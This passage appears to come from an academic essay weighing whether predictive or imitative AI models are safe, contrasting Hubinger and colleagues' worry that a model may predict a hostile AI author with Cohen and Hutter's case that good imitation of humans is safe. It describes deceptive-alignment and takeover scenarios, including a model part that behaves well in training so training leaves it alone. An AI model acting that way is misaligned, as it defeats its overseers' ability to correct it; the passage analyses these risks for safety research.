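They compare this with a record of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been grandmasters, but by 2022 a computer would almost certainly have played it. Research could go the same way. Suppose a model expects 99 per cent of reports on a subject to come from people and 1 per cent from AI systems. It then has to predict a report so good that only one human report in 100,000 would match it, though one AI report in 100 would. The odds are

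(0.01 × 0.01) : (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 10 : 1

in favour of an AI author. The better the work a developer asks for, the less likely it is that the model predicts a person.

A prediction is dangerous if the model imagines a hostile AI as the author, because it would then try to write what that AI would write. This is true even if the model isn't hostile itself and is less capable than the AI it imagines. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a researcher who does his best to say whatever a malicious superintelligence would say. His advice would be unsafe to follow even though he is only human.

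Developers can make the model more likely to predict text written by humans by asking about the near future, or about a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But asking about an unlikely scenario can backfire. If the model assigns some probability to a hostile AI that can fake evidence already existing, it may rate such an AI as more probable than the disaster. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the approach to work only up to the level that some conceivable group of people could achieve.

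How much this threatens a direct predictor depends on how developers train it. A predictor trained on the verdicts of real assemblies learns only from human conclusions, so it is unlikely to predict what any other author would write. The danger is greater if developers skip that training and ask a pre-trained model what a thousand researchers would conclude after ten years. Those researchers would use AI systems throughout, so even an accurate prediction would partly be a prediction of what AI would write. If developers filled the group with copies of an imitator, which is the cheapest way to get labels for a single step, an AI would also have written every contribution.

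Iterated amplification is more exposed than a predictor of real assemblies to the risk of predicting an AI instead of people. From the second round on, its labels depend on answers from models, so the next model may well learn to predict what an AI would say. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model might predict what the whole process will eventually produce, in which case early predictions could influence the end result. They think careful decomposition might avoid this, since there is in theory only one possible end result if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the question it came from. But if one model in the series began to predict a hostile AI, later models could inherit the fault. The sceptic therefore has the stronger argument on this point, provided real people supply the verdicts.

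### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter think that fears of this kind are mostly misplaced. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards being a good one. So they think anyone who predicts such a takeover should be able to justify each step that leads to it.

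In one such story, a part of the model with its own goals behaves well in training so that training leaves it alone, then pursues those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have to treat the world as something that continues after the next adjustment to the model, and nothing in the task of imitation teaches it to. They add that another part of the network would have to do the actual imitating. The part with its own goals would only approve the output, which takes no intelligence, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

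In another scenario, the model learns to pursue people's goals as well as possible instead of as a person would, because the first rule is simpler. Cohen and Hutter point out that the training data contradict this rule. Even people who work obsessively on a task don't first take over the world to make sure they finish it, and a model capable of taking over the world should be able to learn the difference between the two rules.

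Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that comes to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI. It would predict what a human author would write next, and since human authors don't know how to take over the world, the plan in the story wouldn't work. Hubinger and colleagues would accept that a predictor can't exceed its own ability, but they think many human-level attempts could still do great harm. The two groups disagree partly about whose writing the model would predict. Cohen and Hutter's model has learned from human actions, so it would predict a human author unless somebody deliberately started a story by someone else. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a request for work beyond human ability would also lead the model to predict a nonhuman author.

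Cohen and Hutter's argument considerably supports premise 6 when a model imitates people doing things that people really do, and it supports the first rounds of amplification for the same reason. The argument is weaker for a predictor of 349,525 perfectly organised officials, because no such group has ever existed for the predictor to resemble, and weaker still if models wrote the labels. It also concerns only human extinction, so a model that is harmless in their sense could still repeat the assembly's mistake about the survey and recommend basins that leak.
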